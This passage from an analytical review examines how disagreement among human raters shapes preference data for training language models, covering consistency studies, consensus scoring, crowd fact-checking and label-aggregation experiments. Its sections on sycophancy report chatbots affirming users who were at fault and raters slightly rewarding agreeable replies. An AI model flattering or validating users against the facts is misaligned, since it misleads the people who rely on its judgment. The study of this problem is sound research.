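| Genuine preference, though perhaps not a settled one | A reply agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person scored 63 and 85 | 1 | Use for training |

It is hard to think of an opinion about greetings that would justify scoring this one both 10 and 100, although the scores may have depended on which other replies the rater saw alongside it.

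The larger figure of 136 is less reliable. Only 65 of those pairs had identical replies, so in the other 71 the rater may have had a good reason to change the score. The paper also reports that the typical PRISM rater gave conflicting scores to more than half of the similar prompts they rated. That figure seems to come from a much wider search that matched prompts, and it probably includes different replies to the same prompt, which a rater can score differently without being inconsistent.

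The 44 cases also can't show how common each type is, because the researchers selected them for their inconsistent scores. Eighteen were greetings, thanks and similar exchanges, and only four involved contested values. The researchers classified three of those four as constructed preferences and one as genuine. They classified every inconsistent score on a greeting as a non-attitude, but that result partly reflects their coding criteria, one of which was whether a stable preference was plausible for that kind of content. They acknowledge that other researchers might classify borderline cases differently.

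### What filtering for consistency removes

In the second dataset, PluriHarms, people rated how harmful it would be to answer various prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues found three pairs of prompts that they judged to have the same meaning. A rater's two scores for a pair were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to manipulate boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown.

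The researchers then simulated panels of five raters and labelled a prompt harmful if most of the panel scored it above 50. Leaving out the less consistent raters changed the majority label on 18.6% of prompts. According to the appendix, 17 labels changed when the panels came only from the more consistent half of raters, and 11 changed when they came only from the less consistent half. Some of the changes may therefore have come simply from using different people.

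This experiment also uses "inconsistent" in an unusual sense. The researchers grouped prompts by theme, such as self-harm or privacy, and measured how much each person's scores varied within a theme compared with random selections of that person's scores. Someone who gives 90 to a request for ways to hurt oneself and 20 to a question about warning signs will have widely varying scores within the self-harm theme, but may simply have read the prompts carefully.

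The more consistent half of raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average than the less consistent half. Ghafouri and colleagues infer that inconsistency biases labels towards permissiveness. But strict people may be more consistent because they object to whole topics, while permissive people judge case by case. If so, a developer who filtered for consistency would be choosing stricter values while believing they were only cleaning the data. The researchers leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

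They also respond to several objections, including that better statistical models could absorb the noise, for example by estimating each rater's reliability. They reply that an answer with no preference behind it needs different treatment from one that depends on wording, and that the bias towards permissiveness isn't the symmetrical error that standard models assume. The first part of this reply is stronger, because the second relies on the disputed measure of consistency.

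Errors that most raters share do not cancel out, even in a large dataset. Developers also can't easily solve the problem by screening out careless raters. Ghafouri and colleagues report that the inconsistencies persisted among raters who passed attention checks, and that demographic, political and psychological traits predicted almost none of the variation.

Cost seems a weak objection to repeating some questions. At 50 cents a label, repeating 5% of the questions in a 10,000-label project would add $250 to a $5,000 budget. Ghafouri and colleagues concede that nobody knows how widespread the problem is or how much it affects finished models.

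*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a more direct test. Participants chose between two replies to questions from their own ChatGPT histories, one written with access to personal information about them and one without. Three days later, ten of them judged some of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same reply in 51 of 75 comparisons (68%). The rate was 74% when the first preference was strong and 59% when it was slight, but with so few comparisons this difference could easily be due to chance.

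The 68% comes from a small sample, but it helps in interpreting agreement between raters. Leaving ties aside, people who picked the reply they prefer 80% of the time would repeat their choice on 68% of pairs (0.8² + 0.2²). Two people with identical tastes who were equally inconsistent would also agree with each other 68% of the time. The raters OpenAI screened for InstructGPT agreed with one another 73% of the time. The tasks were different, but people who share all their values could plausibly agree about that often.

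### When several replies are acceptable

A rater who has to choose one reply may think the other is fine too. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, removed the forced choice. They wrote prompts based on Malaysian online discussions of subjects such as religion, language and work, and had three language models answer each one. Three participants marked each reply as acceptable or not and gave a short reason. The final data covered 20 participants and 107 prompts.

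On 85 prompts (79%), at least two replies were each approved by two or more of the three raters. One prompt was about showing solidarity with Gaza at work. All three raters approved a reply that offered practical advice, and two also approved one that weighed moral principle against career obligations. A developer who kept only the most popular reply would discard the second, even though most of the raters approved it.

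With three raters, however, a majority is easy to get. Participants accepted 625 of the 963 replies they judged, or 65%. If each judgment had been independent and random, with a 65% chance of acceptance, a reply would win at least two of three votes 72% of the time, and about 80% of prompts would have two or more such replies. The observed share was 79%, close to what chance would produce. When the researchers required all three raters to approve, the share fell to 21.5%, compared with about 18% by chance.

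This undermines the word "consensus" more than it undermines the finding that people accept several answers. Individual participants accepted more than one reply 70% of the time, regardless of how the researchers combined the votes. The participants' written reasons also make it unlikely that everyone was approving replies at random. But 20 people can't represent Malaysia, and Chua and colleagues don't claim that they do.

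The study also reports that choosing a single winner makes one set of replies look dominant. The replies in position A won on 57 prompts, compared with 36 for B and 14 for C, even though all three positions had majority approval about equally often. Part of A's lead may come from tie-breaking, since 44 prompts had no unique winner.

Two replies can both be acceptable even if most people prefer one of them, and a majority label can correctly record that preference. The risk is that a developer then trains the model against the losing reply as though something were wrong with it. If all five Churchill raters found both replies acceptable, "rejected" would be a misleading name for B.

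### The replies that raters never see

Raters can disagree only about the replies they are shown. Suppose someone tells a chatbot that they are struggling with a loss. Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others would prefer secular comfort. If both replies are secular, the two groups may agree on which is better, and the label will not reflect this difference in what they want.

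In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) tested how often this might happen. The Meta-led team surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose among four replies to everyday requests. The researchers had prepared three of the replies, two representing opposite values and one a balance between them. The fourth was a language model's default answer.

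The values came from two scales developed by the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones, and the other from "survival" values, which emphasise economic and physical security, to "self-expression" values, which emphasise personal autonomy. People in every country were spread widely across both scales. When answering in English, all 21 language models fell almost entirely in the secular, self-expression corner, a range that covered only 41% of the people surveyed.

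Some of the spread among people may be noise. Each participant saw 20 prompts, about 14 of them on these two scales, so a person's position on each scale rested on roughly seven choices. Someone who picked at random would tend to come out as moderate. Such noise doesn't explain why 21 models from different developers cluster in one corner. However, an AI judge placed the models there, and its labels matched the researchers' own only 80–91% of the time.

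Developers usually produce the replies for comparison by running a model several times independently. Across the models tested, a set of four such replies included a traditional one 15% of the time on average. Zhang, Milli and colleagues instead asked a model to write four replies at once that represented diverse values. They call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of reply makes another of the same kind less likely. The share of sets with a traditional reply rose to 60%, and the share with a survival-oriented reply rose from 30% to 53%.

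They used this method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. Two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English, and at least ten people judged replies to each of 2,582 prompts. Raters may agree less on this dataset than on an older one because its replies differ more in their values, but that would be a poor reason to consider its labels worse.

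### Why high agreement can mean easy questions

Agreement also depends on how far apart the two replies are in quality. Under the Bradley–Terry model, if one reply scores 2 points higher than another, 88% of raters prefer it and two raters agree 79% of the time. If the gap is 0.41, as on the Churchill pair, the same raters, working just as carefully, would agree only 52% of the time.

Gooding and Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that agreement in OpenAI's summary data varied with the summaries being compared. OpenAI's researchers agreed with each other about 65% of the time when comparing two summaries from the same trained model, and about 80% of the time when comparing a weaker model's summary with one written by a person. In one comparison, all 22 votes went to the same summary, while in another they split 11–11.

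A developer who keeps only the pairs with high agreement will therefore keep mostly pairs in which one reply is plainly better. Contested pairs will be among the first removed, because opposing camps split the ratings almost evenly. The developer could then report excellent agreement on a dataset that has lost most of its difficult questions. Selecting for strong preferences can have the same effect. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, for example, discarded slight preferences because people repeated them less reliably.

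Gooding and Mansoor trained reward models on four sets of 2,000 comparisons. The set with mixed agreement levels gave the most accurate model, and the one with the lowest agreement gave by far the worst. They suspect that a model trained only on obvious choices learns superficial signs of quality. Their results support including difficult comparisons, but not seeking out disagreement for its own sake. The comparisons were also between summaries, where a close vote may mean only that the two are about equally good.

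### Noise to remove or variation to keep

Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, recommend that developers reduce noise with clear instructions, practice rounds, short tasks and pilot studies to find out why people disagree. How to treat the remaining disagreement depends on the task. If raters count how often the name Susan appears in a document, any disagreement is an error. If they identify sexist language, they draw on their own beliefs and experience, and the developer should record the range of answers.

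Pursuing agreement between raters too far can make their ratings less meaningful. In one study of television violence, researchers achieved high agreement by using a detailed classification scheme, which put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime drama *Walker, Texas Ranger*. The raters had followed the rules reliably, but few viewers would have recognised the result as a description of violence.

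Kraus and Kroll define noise as variation that hides an item's true label. This definition works for counting Susans, but they also say that subjective tasks have no single true label, so noise needs a different definition there. One option is to count as noise any part of a rater's answer that would change if the same person carefully reread the item.

In their case study, Kraus and Kroll had to choose between two programs that block controversial questions. They asked 80 people about 50 questions on which the programs disagreed. Agreement among the raters was low, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.21. Each person judged a question only once, so the study can't show how much of the disagreement would have lasted if people had been asked again. Kraus and Kroll value disagreement, but the company needed one program, so they averaged the answers and chose the stricter one.

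Xu, Santosh and Plank argue in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* that human label variation, meaning legitimate disagreement as opposed to error, reflects the plurality of human values. They say developers should preserve it as an end in itself (*Selbstzweck* in German), even when it doesn't improve a model's performance. They want developers to choose raters as carefully as survey researchers choose respondents and to publish every rater's labels. Where an institution needs one decision, they suggest following courts, which issue a binding ruling but also record the dissenting opinions.

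Both sides would correct errors and keep real differences on subjective questions, but they disagree about keeping those differences when it brings no practical benefit. Kraus and Kroll would keep them to build models that suit their users, while Xu and colleagues think people's views deserve a place in the data regardless. Xu and colleagues' position is closer to a claim about authority than about evidence, and it needs a further argument about whose views deserve that place. It also gives no reason to preserve an answer like the 10, 50 and 100 for a greeting, which may not express a view at all.

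Xu and colleagues describe a case in which 100 people read that technological advances generally come in waves, then judged whether it follows that advances in electronics come in waves. Eighty-two said yes, 17 said the first statement didn't settle it, and one said the two statements contradicted each other. The 17 have a reasonable point, because what is generally true of technology may not hold for electronics. The single vote for a contradiction looks like a slip. Neither taking the majority label nor keeping every label separates the reasonable disagreement from the apparent slip.

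*Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025) criticises much of the earlier research for overlooking the mixture of noise and signal in label variation. Xu and colleagues accept that the two are still hard to separate, and that asking raters for their reasons helps but doesn't solve the problem.

Statistical methods can help separate error from real disagreement. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) divides variation in labels into the difficulty of the item, stable differences between people, and the way particular people respond to one another's judgments. In its case study, some pairs of people consistently agreed and others consistently diverged, which random error would not explain. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) proposes a model that uses raters' backgrounds to remove unreliable labels while keeping systematic disagreements between groups. On artificial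 data with known right answers, the model recovered those answers better than traditional methods of combining labels. But if the two Churchill camps didn't match any background the developer had recorded, the model might treat a lasting difference of values as noise.

For more direct evidence, a developer would have to ask several people about each pair and ask some of them twice, which can separate raters changing their own answers from lasting disagreement between raters. PRISM contains some repeated judgments, but no two participants judged the same items. In MultiPref, several people judged the same pairs, but no repeated judgments are reported.

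## Studies that check consensus against an outside standard

Asking raters the same question twice shows how consistent their answers are, but not whether they are right. To test that, researchers compare the answers with a standard from outside the group. Few such standards exist for contested labels, and the ones researchers use are often another group's agreement. These can still be useful checks. A panel of doctors who have read the clinical trials is a better check than five more raters, even though the panel's answers are also opinions.

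### Tests without an answer key

Psychologists faced this problem long before AI developers did. A leadership test might ask soldiers to rate, from 1 to 9, how appropriate it is to reprimand a subordinate in front of the whole unit, and no manual gives the right number. Legree, Psotka and colleagues (2005), in *Using Consensus Based Measurement to Assess Emotional Intelligence*, argue for using the average answer of everyone who takes the test as the standard. If the average for the public reprimand is 3, a soldier who answers 8 is five points off. In the simplest version, a soldier's score is the average of these distances over all the questions, and smaller is better.

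One check is to compare the raters' consensus with experts' ratings. On a test for supervisors that listed 198 possible actions, the average ratings of the people who took the test correlated at 0.72 with the experts' average ratings. Only a few experts took part, so their averages were noisy, which lowers the correlation. Psychologists correct for this by dividing the correlation by the square root of the product of the two sets of averages' reliabilities. The corrected figure was 0.95, an estimate of what the correlation would be if both sets of averages were perfectly reliable. Three other tests used more experts, and their two sets of averages correlated at 0.89, 0.91 and 0.96 without correction.

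The 0.96 comes from a test of military leadership. The 355 cadets who took it had no years of service and the 50 lieutenant colonels had 18 on average, yet the two groups' averages were nearly interchangeable. Individually, the colonels did better, with a mean score of 0.82 compared with 0.73 for the top quarter of cadets. The cadets seem to have made more mistakes, but in different directions, so they mostly cancelled out.

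Legree and colleagues note that this works only if the errors aren't systematic. Cadets and colonels belong to the same army and may make the same errors, which would leave the correlation just as high.

Crash records are a better check, because they don't consist of anyone's ratings. Legree and colleagues asked 387 soldiers how much a driver should slow down in 14 conditions, such as snow, worn tyres or a family row about money. Soldiers whose answers were closer to the group's average tended to have been at fault in fewer crashes. The correlations were weak, between 0.11 and 0.20 in size across two driving tests, so neither test accounted for more than 4% of the variation in crash records. That is still more than stable personal traits usually account for. But the result shows only that unusual answers tend to be worse than average ones. The average answer could still be wrong, because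 everybody might slow down too little for snow.

The method's defenders admit that it can go wrong on some questions, such as whether the United States should have invaded Iraq. For controversial subjects, they suggest scoring the same answers against several groups' averages. Like the versions of cultural consensus theory that allow more than one answer key, this approach does not establish which group is right.

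### Scoring people who may know more than the key

A scoring key made from averages can penalize people who are better than average. In *Measuring emotional intelligence with the MSCEIT 2*, Mayer, Caruso and colleagues describe how they dealt with this problem in the MSCEIT, a test of emotional intelligence. Test-takers typically judge which emotion a face shows, or how a feeling might change after some event.

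At first they argued that the general public could set the answer key, because emotional expressions and language had evolved and so what most people see in a face should be correct. In the usual form of this scoring, an answer's score is the proportion of people who gave it. Suppose a photograph shows contempt, but 70% of people call it anger and 20% call it contempt. The wrong answer then scores 0.70 and the right one 0.20. A person who consistently sees what most people miss would score near the bottom.

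Critics objected that a public key might fail to identify people especially good at understanding emotions, so Mayer and colleagues recommended a key set by experts. Twenty-one members of a society of emotion researchers answered the test. A test-taker who gave the same answer as 81% of them scored 0.81.

The change made little difference. Legree and colleagues report that people's scores under the two keys correlated at 0.98. Perhaps the public, taken together, reads emotions as well as researchers do, or perhaps researchers share the public's beliefs about emotions, including the wrong ones. The experts did agree with one another more (a kappa of 0.43, compared with 0.31 and 0.38 in two groups of ordinary test-takers). This may be because they knew more, or because they had all read the same papers.

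Legree and colleagues reply more generally that if the average of a varied group is more accurate than most of its members, a top performer is someone who comes close to that average, as the colonels did. This is a good answer when people err at random, but not when most of them share the same error. Barry Marshall would have done badly on a consensus-scored test about ulcers in 1983, because few doctors then accepted his view that bacteria cause them.

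Developers of such tests also have to decide how to score an answer's closeness to the consensus. MacCann, Roberts and colleagues scored 102 people's answers to two parts of the MSCEIT by five methods in *Consensus scoring and empirical option weighting of performance-based Emotional Intelligence (EI) tests*. If only the most common answer earns a mark, the person who correctly saw contempt gets 0 instead of 0.20.

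The MSCEIT 2, released in 2025, replaced counts of separate votes with an answer key that eight psychologists worked out together. The eight, who had published on emotion, marked every answer option on 159 draft questions, with research summaries to consult. They discussed the questions on which they disagreed and discarded those without a clear answer. Mayer and colleagues call this "veridical scoring". The key still depends on agreement, but the psychologists could challenge one another and point to published findings. However, the test now leaves out questions that specialists can't agree on, which may include some that would best identify an exceptional test-taker.

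### Lay crowds and professional fact-checkers

Crowds have done well at judging whether news stories are accurate, a question that has a correct answer. *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (Allen, Arechar and colleagues, 2021) examined 207 articles that Facebook's algorithms had flagged for checking. Three professional fact-checkers researched each article, and 1,128 Americans separately rated the articles after reading only the headline and opening lines. The average rating of a small, politically balanced group correlated with the fact-checkers' average about as well as the fact-checkers' ratings correlated with one another.

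The fact-checkers' average is also a consensus, of three people who often disagreed. But it is a stronger standard than the expert key for emotions, because the fact-checkers had looked up evidence that the crowd never saw. Balancing the crowd by party probably also made its average more accurate, because if Democrats are too ready to believe one story and Republicans another, their errors partly cancel.

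Crowds did less well in *Moderating with the Mob* (Godel, Sanderson and colleagues, 2021), in which ordinary people and fact-checkers judged 135 popular stories within 72 hours of publication. The crowds fell short of the fact-checkers, even when an algorithm combined their answers, and they did best when the researchers counted only people who knew a lot about politics. Casual readers may have less information for judging new stories.

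Political balance also does not correct a bias that both parties share. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, instructed language models to write more or less assertively and asked crowdworkers to mark the errors. The crowdworkers missed factual errors that more careful expert checks caught, and missed more when the writing was assertive. The weakness was in the readers, but the size of the effect may have changed because the models in that study are long out of date.

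### Whether raters reward flattery

Raters may also share a bias toward replies that agree with the user, which RLHF would then teach models to produce. This is a common explanation of sycophancy, the fault that led OpenAI to withdraw an update to GPT-4o in 2025. *Towards understanding sycophancy in language models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2024) supported this explanation by showing that replies in Anthropic's preference data were more likely to be preferred if they matched the user's beliefs.

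Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, point out that agreeing with a user who is right isn't sycophancy. If someone writes that the Earth orbits the Sun, it is right to agree. A test of the explanation therefore has to account for whether the user's claim was valid, as their test does.

The study sampled conversations from Anthropic's HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena (where members of the public vote on replies) and Community Alignment (which covers five countries). It kept the roughly 42,000 conversations in which the user made at least one claim. An AI grader labelled each claim as valid, partially valid, invalid, unsupported, contested, value-based or unverifiable. It also rated each reply's agreeability on a seven-point scale from 0 (strong challenge) through 3 (neutral) to 6 (explicit validation).

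The main measure is the share of pairs in which the preferred reply was the more agreeable one, minus the share in which it was the less agreeable one.

| Dataset | Preferred reply more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Preferred reply less agreeable | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

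Raters slightly preferred the more agreeable reply. Excluding ties, they chose it 59% of the time in the first two datasets and 52% of the time in Community Alignment.

The simple story also predicts that raters will favour agreement when the user is wrong. Here the datasets part ways.

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
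| Valid, about the user's own actions or work | +15.1 | +11.5 | +3.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

In HH-RLHF, the gap is about 15 points on valid claims and 3.4 on invalid moral claims. In Community Alignment, the gap is slightly negative. Raters who simply enjoyed flattery would not produce this pattern.

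Chatbot Arena does fit the simple story on invalid moral claims, where its gap is the largest in the table. In one of the researchers' own test cases, a landlord ignored black mould for six months and the tenant's daughter fell ill. The tenant now plans to ruin the landlord's ratings from several fake accounts. Both a sycophantic reply and a better one would sympathise, but the sycophantic reply would go along with the plan, while the better one would suggest a single honest review.

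The individual figures call for some caution because Bhattacharjee and colleagues report any category with more than 100 comparisons. If a category had only 100, half of them ties, its gap would be uncertain by about 13 points either way. With that much uncertainty, the +23.4 gap would still be positive, but the −2.3 gap could easily be zero.

The researchers also counted two kinds of outright failure. Unwarranted agreement means endorsing a claim the reply should have challenged, and unwarranted challenge means challenging a claim it should have accepted. Preferred replies were slightly more likely than rejected ones to show unwarranted agreement, by 2.3 points in HH-RLHF, 2.0 in Chatbot Arena and 0.1 in Community Alignment. They were less likely to show unwarranted challenge, by 2.5, 4.1 and 0.7 points respectively. Part of the apparent preference for agreement is therefore a reasonable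 dislike of replies that correct people who were right.

Overall, the preference for agreement was stronger when the user seemed defensive or wanted the matter closed. When Chatbot Arena users made invalid claims but invited criticism, voters slightly preferred the less agreeable reply (a gap of −3.5).

Differences in who did the rating, and what they were asked to do, may partly explain why the datasets differ so much. In Chatbot Arena, the voters are the users, so someone who has just described a quarrel and then picks the better reply is judging a dispute they are part of. Anthropic's crowdworkers were asked to choose as if the requests were their own, and Community Alignment was designed to record diverse values. But the conversations and replies also differ, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of who was rating. Three of the researchers had also helped to build Community Alignment,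 the dataset that comes out best.

These results don't rule out human feedback as a cause of inappropriate agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues acknowledge that a reward model trained mostly on valid claims might learn to reward agreement in general, and they didn't train a model on these labels to test this. In their other experiments, inappropriate agreement was about 3 points higher when a small model was trained with AI judges whose criteria stressed values such as supportiveness than when the judges had the opposite criteria. Placing a matching user profile before the question raised it by about 7 points on average across 14 models.

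### Who checks the grader

All these results depend on the AI grader's judgments of which claims are valid, which again raises the question of an outside standard. To validate the grader, three of the researchers judged 299 replies for inappropriate agreement, discussed their disagreements and then each settled their own labels. The grader matched their majority label on 275 replies (92%). In a further check on 99 replies, it matched the agreed verdict of five experts 93% of the time.

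In the larger check, the grader caught all 131 replies that the majority considered inappropriately agreeable. Its only errors were flagging 24 replies that the majority considered acceptable. It was more accurate when the three researchers were unanimous (93%) than when they split two to one (79%), so it was less reliable on the cases most like contested labels.

That check covers the yes-or-no verdict, but the gaps in the tables come from the seven-step scale. When the researchers had two other AI models grade the same pairs, any two graders agreed on which reply was more agreeable, or that neither was, only 54–61% of the time (kappa of 0.29 to 0.41). The averages were much more consistent across graders than the individual judgments. With all three graders, the overall gap was between 7 and 11 points in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena and between 1.5 and 3.4 in Community Alignment.

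The overall finding of a weak preference for agreement is therefore fairly solid. The figures for moral claims are less solid, because an AI model assigned the "invalid" label there. The researchers say their method doesn't extend to questions of advice, taste or values that have no available reference.

People show a stronger preference for sycophancy in studies that let them talk to an openly sycophantic assistant. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports an experiment in which 500 people tried a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging assistant, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and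 Promotes Dependence* (2025) also reports a clear preference for unconditional validation. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) warns developers that a reply may earn a good rating by agreeing with the user instead of giving accurate or useful feedback.

These findings are compatible with the weak preference in the datasets. The experimenters made their assistants differ sharply, while in many pairs in preference data the two responses are equally agreeable. Participants also chose which assistant they wanted to keep talking to, rather than judging which gave better advice.

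### A forum's verdict as the moral standard

In *ELEPHANT*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) take a different approach to questions without an answer key. They define social sycophancy as protecting a user's self-image too much, by affirming it or by avoiding any challenge to it, and they judge how much is too much by comparing chatbots with people.

Much of the material comes from the Reddit forum r/AmITheAsshole, where people describe a personal conflict and strangers vote on whether the writer was at fault. In one post, the writer had visited a park without bins and left bags of rubbish hanging on a tree. GPT-4o replied that the writer wasn't at fault and called the intention to clean up "commendable". The top comment said the writer was at fault, because visitors to a park without bins are expected to take their rubbish home.

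The benchmark includes 2,000 posts whose writers the forum found at fault. In response to these posts, 11 language models protected the writer's self-image 46 percentage points more often than the top-voted human comments did. In response to more general requests for advice, the models offered emotional validation 72% of the time, compared with 22% for people.

The size of that difference depends on who sets the baseline. Top-voted comments come from strangers competing for votes on a forum, and a friend answering the same question would probably be kinder. In an earlier version, *Social Sycophancy*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) called the verdicts an imperfect proxy that may reflect the views of Reddit's users. They mention one finding that the forum judges people not at fault disproportionately often, as well as complaints that it is too harsh.

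As a moral standard, the forum has the same weakness as the majority in the attic example, because a chatbot that notices something all the voters overlooked is marked wrong.

Cheng and colleagues recognise that a model might disagree with the forum because it applies different norms, not because it is flattering anyone. To distinguish these explanations, they took 1,591 posts in which the forum had cleared the writer and had GPT-4o rewrite each from the other party's point of view. A model that applies any moral view consistently should side with the same person both times. On average, the models told both parties that they weren't at fault in 48% of the pairs.

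This test is the more convincing half of the study because it relies much less on the forum being right. It still relies on the forum to identify conflicts in which one side was wrong. If both people behaved reasonably, a model limited to "at fault" or "not at fault" would be correct to clear them both. The rewriting may also have changed the facts, since wrongdoers tend to leave things out when they tell the story.

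Cheng and colleagues say that preference datasets reward social sycophancy. The earlier version of their paper reports that, across 1,404 requests for personal advice, preferred replies contained more emotional validation and more hedged language than rejected ones, but were no more likely to accept the user's assumptions. One of the three datasets records an AI's preferences rather than people's. These results fit reasonably well with what Bhattacharjee and colleagues found. Raters seem to like a warm tone, but there is less evidence that they want a chatbot to endorse whatever they believe.

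People tend to keep using such standards after forgetting their caveats. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) reuses the same posts and pairs to compare chatbots' apps with the versions that programmers access. The forum's accuracy matters little for this comparison because both versions are given the same test, but it would matter a good deal if a developer trained a chatbot to match the verdicts.

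### Panels of physicians

Expert panels are a natural alternative to forums. OpenAI's *HealthBench* (2025) tests chatbots on 5,000 health conversations, using criteria written by 262 physicians who have, between them, practised in 60 countries. Most of the criteria apply to only one conversation each. Another 34 cover recurring situations, such as possible emergencies, and OpenAI applied one of these to a conversation only where several physicians agreed it was relevant. An AI model then checks whether each reply meets the criteria.

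Agreement among physicians is better supported than agreement on a forum, because physicians can draw on trials, guidelines and earlier patients' outcomes, all of which can prove a physician wrong. If physicians all say that sudden weakness on one side of the body needs an ambulance, the best explanation is that they know it does.

Agreeing on a criterion is easier than agreeing on whether a reply meets it. When physicians judged the same replies against the agreed criteria, they gave the same verdict only about 55% to 75% of the time, depending on the topic. It is easy to tell whether a reply mentions an ambulance, but whether it hedges the right amount or gives the right level of detail is partly a matter of taste. OpenAI's AI grader matched the physicians about as well as they matched one another. That is reassuring on topics where the physicians mostly agreed, but much less so where they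 agreed only about 55% of the time, which is close to chance.

Restricting the test to agreed criteria makes it more reliable but has the same drawback as discarding disputed questions from the MSCEIT 2. Physicians who know all the medical facts can disagree about whether to keep treating a dying patient who wants to go home, a decision that depends partly on what the patient and family value. A chatbot could do very well on the agreed criteria and still handle a conversation about that decision badly.

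## Training experiments with majority labels and the automated judges tested against them

Checking labels against an outside standard can show whether raters were right. To measure how the treatment of their disagreements affects a trained model, researchers have to train the same model several times on the same ratings, combining them differently each time. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2026) did this in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* and found that keeping every rater's answer reduced toxicity about 53% more than keeping only the majority label.

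### Five ways to combine the same ratings

The researchers recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person read five replies to prompts about gender and marked on a five-point scale how much they agreed that each reply was toxic, emotionally aware, sensitive, helpful or stereotyped. A model without safety filtering wrote the replies, and some were vicious. One reply, to a question about a man who had killed a little girl, wished a series of tortures on him. About three people rated each reply, and in 85% of cases they didn't all pick the same point on the scale. That figure overstates the disagreement, because it counts "agree" and "strongly agree" as different answers.

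Ali and colleagues then trained seven open models, all of them versions with their safety restrictions removed. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which skips the reward model and adjusts the language model directly on pairs of replies, one accepted and one rejected. Its loss for each pair is:

−log [1 / (1 + exp(−(s_accepted − s_rejected)))]

Here s is the log-probability that the model being trained gives to a reply, minus the log-probability that the original model gave it. This is the Bradley–Terry loss with s in place of the reward.

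The researchers prepared the toxicity ratings in five ways. An AI judge, GPT-4o-mini, then scored the toxicity of each trained model's replies from 0 to 1.

| Treatment | Result for a reply that three people rated 2, 3 and 5 | Labels kept | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep every rating | 2, 3 and 5 | 5,475 | −0.242 |
| Average and round | 3 | 1,761 | −0.229 |
| Majority label | 2, 3 or 5, at random | 1,761 | −0.158 |
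| One rater's answer | 2, 3 or 5 | 1,761 | −0.146 |
| Unanimous replies only | Left out | About 260 | −0.039 |

"Keeping disagreement" here means only that each rater's judgment became a separate training example, so the data contained contradictory labels for the same reply. The data did not identify which raters had disagreed.

Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries useful information. But averaging the ratings, which leaves a single label per reply, did almost as well as preserving disagreement, so the experiment doesn't show that training has to preserve it. A simpler explanation is that majority voting discards information. With about three raters and a five-point scale, there is often no majority, and the researchers broke ties at random, according to the paper's extended version (2025). That may be why the majority label did hardly better than one rater's answer.

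The amount of data probably matters too. Keeping every rating gave three times as many labels as majority voting, while requiring unanimity removed about six replies in seven, so the poor result for unanimous labels may not be a good measure of their quality. As with the Churchill pair, contradictory labels limit how far training separates two replies, while a single majority label doesn't. Keeping every label should therefore change the model less on any one divided pair, so the larger overall effect must come from something else, such as the extra labels.

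### Whether lower toxicity is the right test

For models without safety training, less toxicity is probably an improvement. But toxicity is a poor measure for choosing between ways of handling rater disagreement, because the raters disagreed about which replies were toxic. Some may have seen the reply about the child's killer as understandable anger. About a fifth of the replies that people rated as emotionally aware also got a toxic rating. A developer who kept only the harshest rating of each reply might reduce toxicity further while ignoring most of the raters.

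The size of the reduction also depends on the training method. When the researchers trained on the combined toxicity and emotional awareness ratings, DPO reduced toxicity by 0.159 and GRPO reduced it by only 0.020. The size of the reduction therefore seems to be a poor measure of how well a method represents the raters.

Ali and colleagues also tested coarser scales. Training on the five-point ratings reduced toxicity by 0.242, on a three-point version by 0.225, and on a yes-or-no version without the neutral answers by 0.198. The researchers made the coarser versions by converting the original ratings, so the results don't show how people would have answered with fewer options.

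The developer's choice of raters made a smaller difference. Men's odds of giving a higher toxicity rating were 18% lower than women's, so if a woman had a 50% chance of calling a reply toxic, a similar man would have about a 45% chance. Models trained on women's ratings were 0.035 less toxic than models trained on men's. Conservatives and Black participants were more likely than liberals and White participants to rate replies as emotionally aware, and models trained on their ratings scored almost 0.05 lower on emotional awareness.

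GPT-4o-mini did the scoring, and its standard may be closer to that of liberal and White raters, so these differences don't show that those raters understand emotions better. Two experts checked 50 of its scores and agreed with about 85% of them, but this too only measures agreement with a small group. Raters within each group also disagreed with one another, with Krippendorff's alpha for toxicity between 0.33 and 0.44. A fairer test would be to show the trained models' replies to people from every group and record how many in each group found them acceptable.

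### Delphi and the approval of crowds

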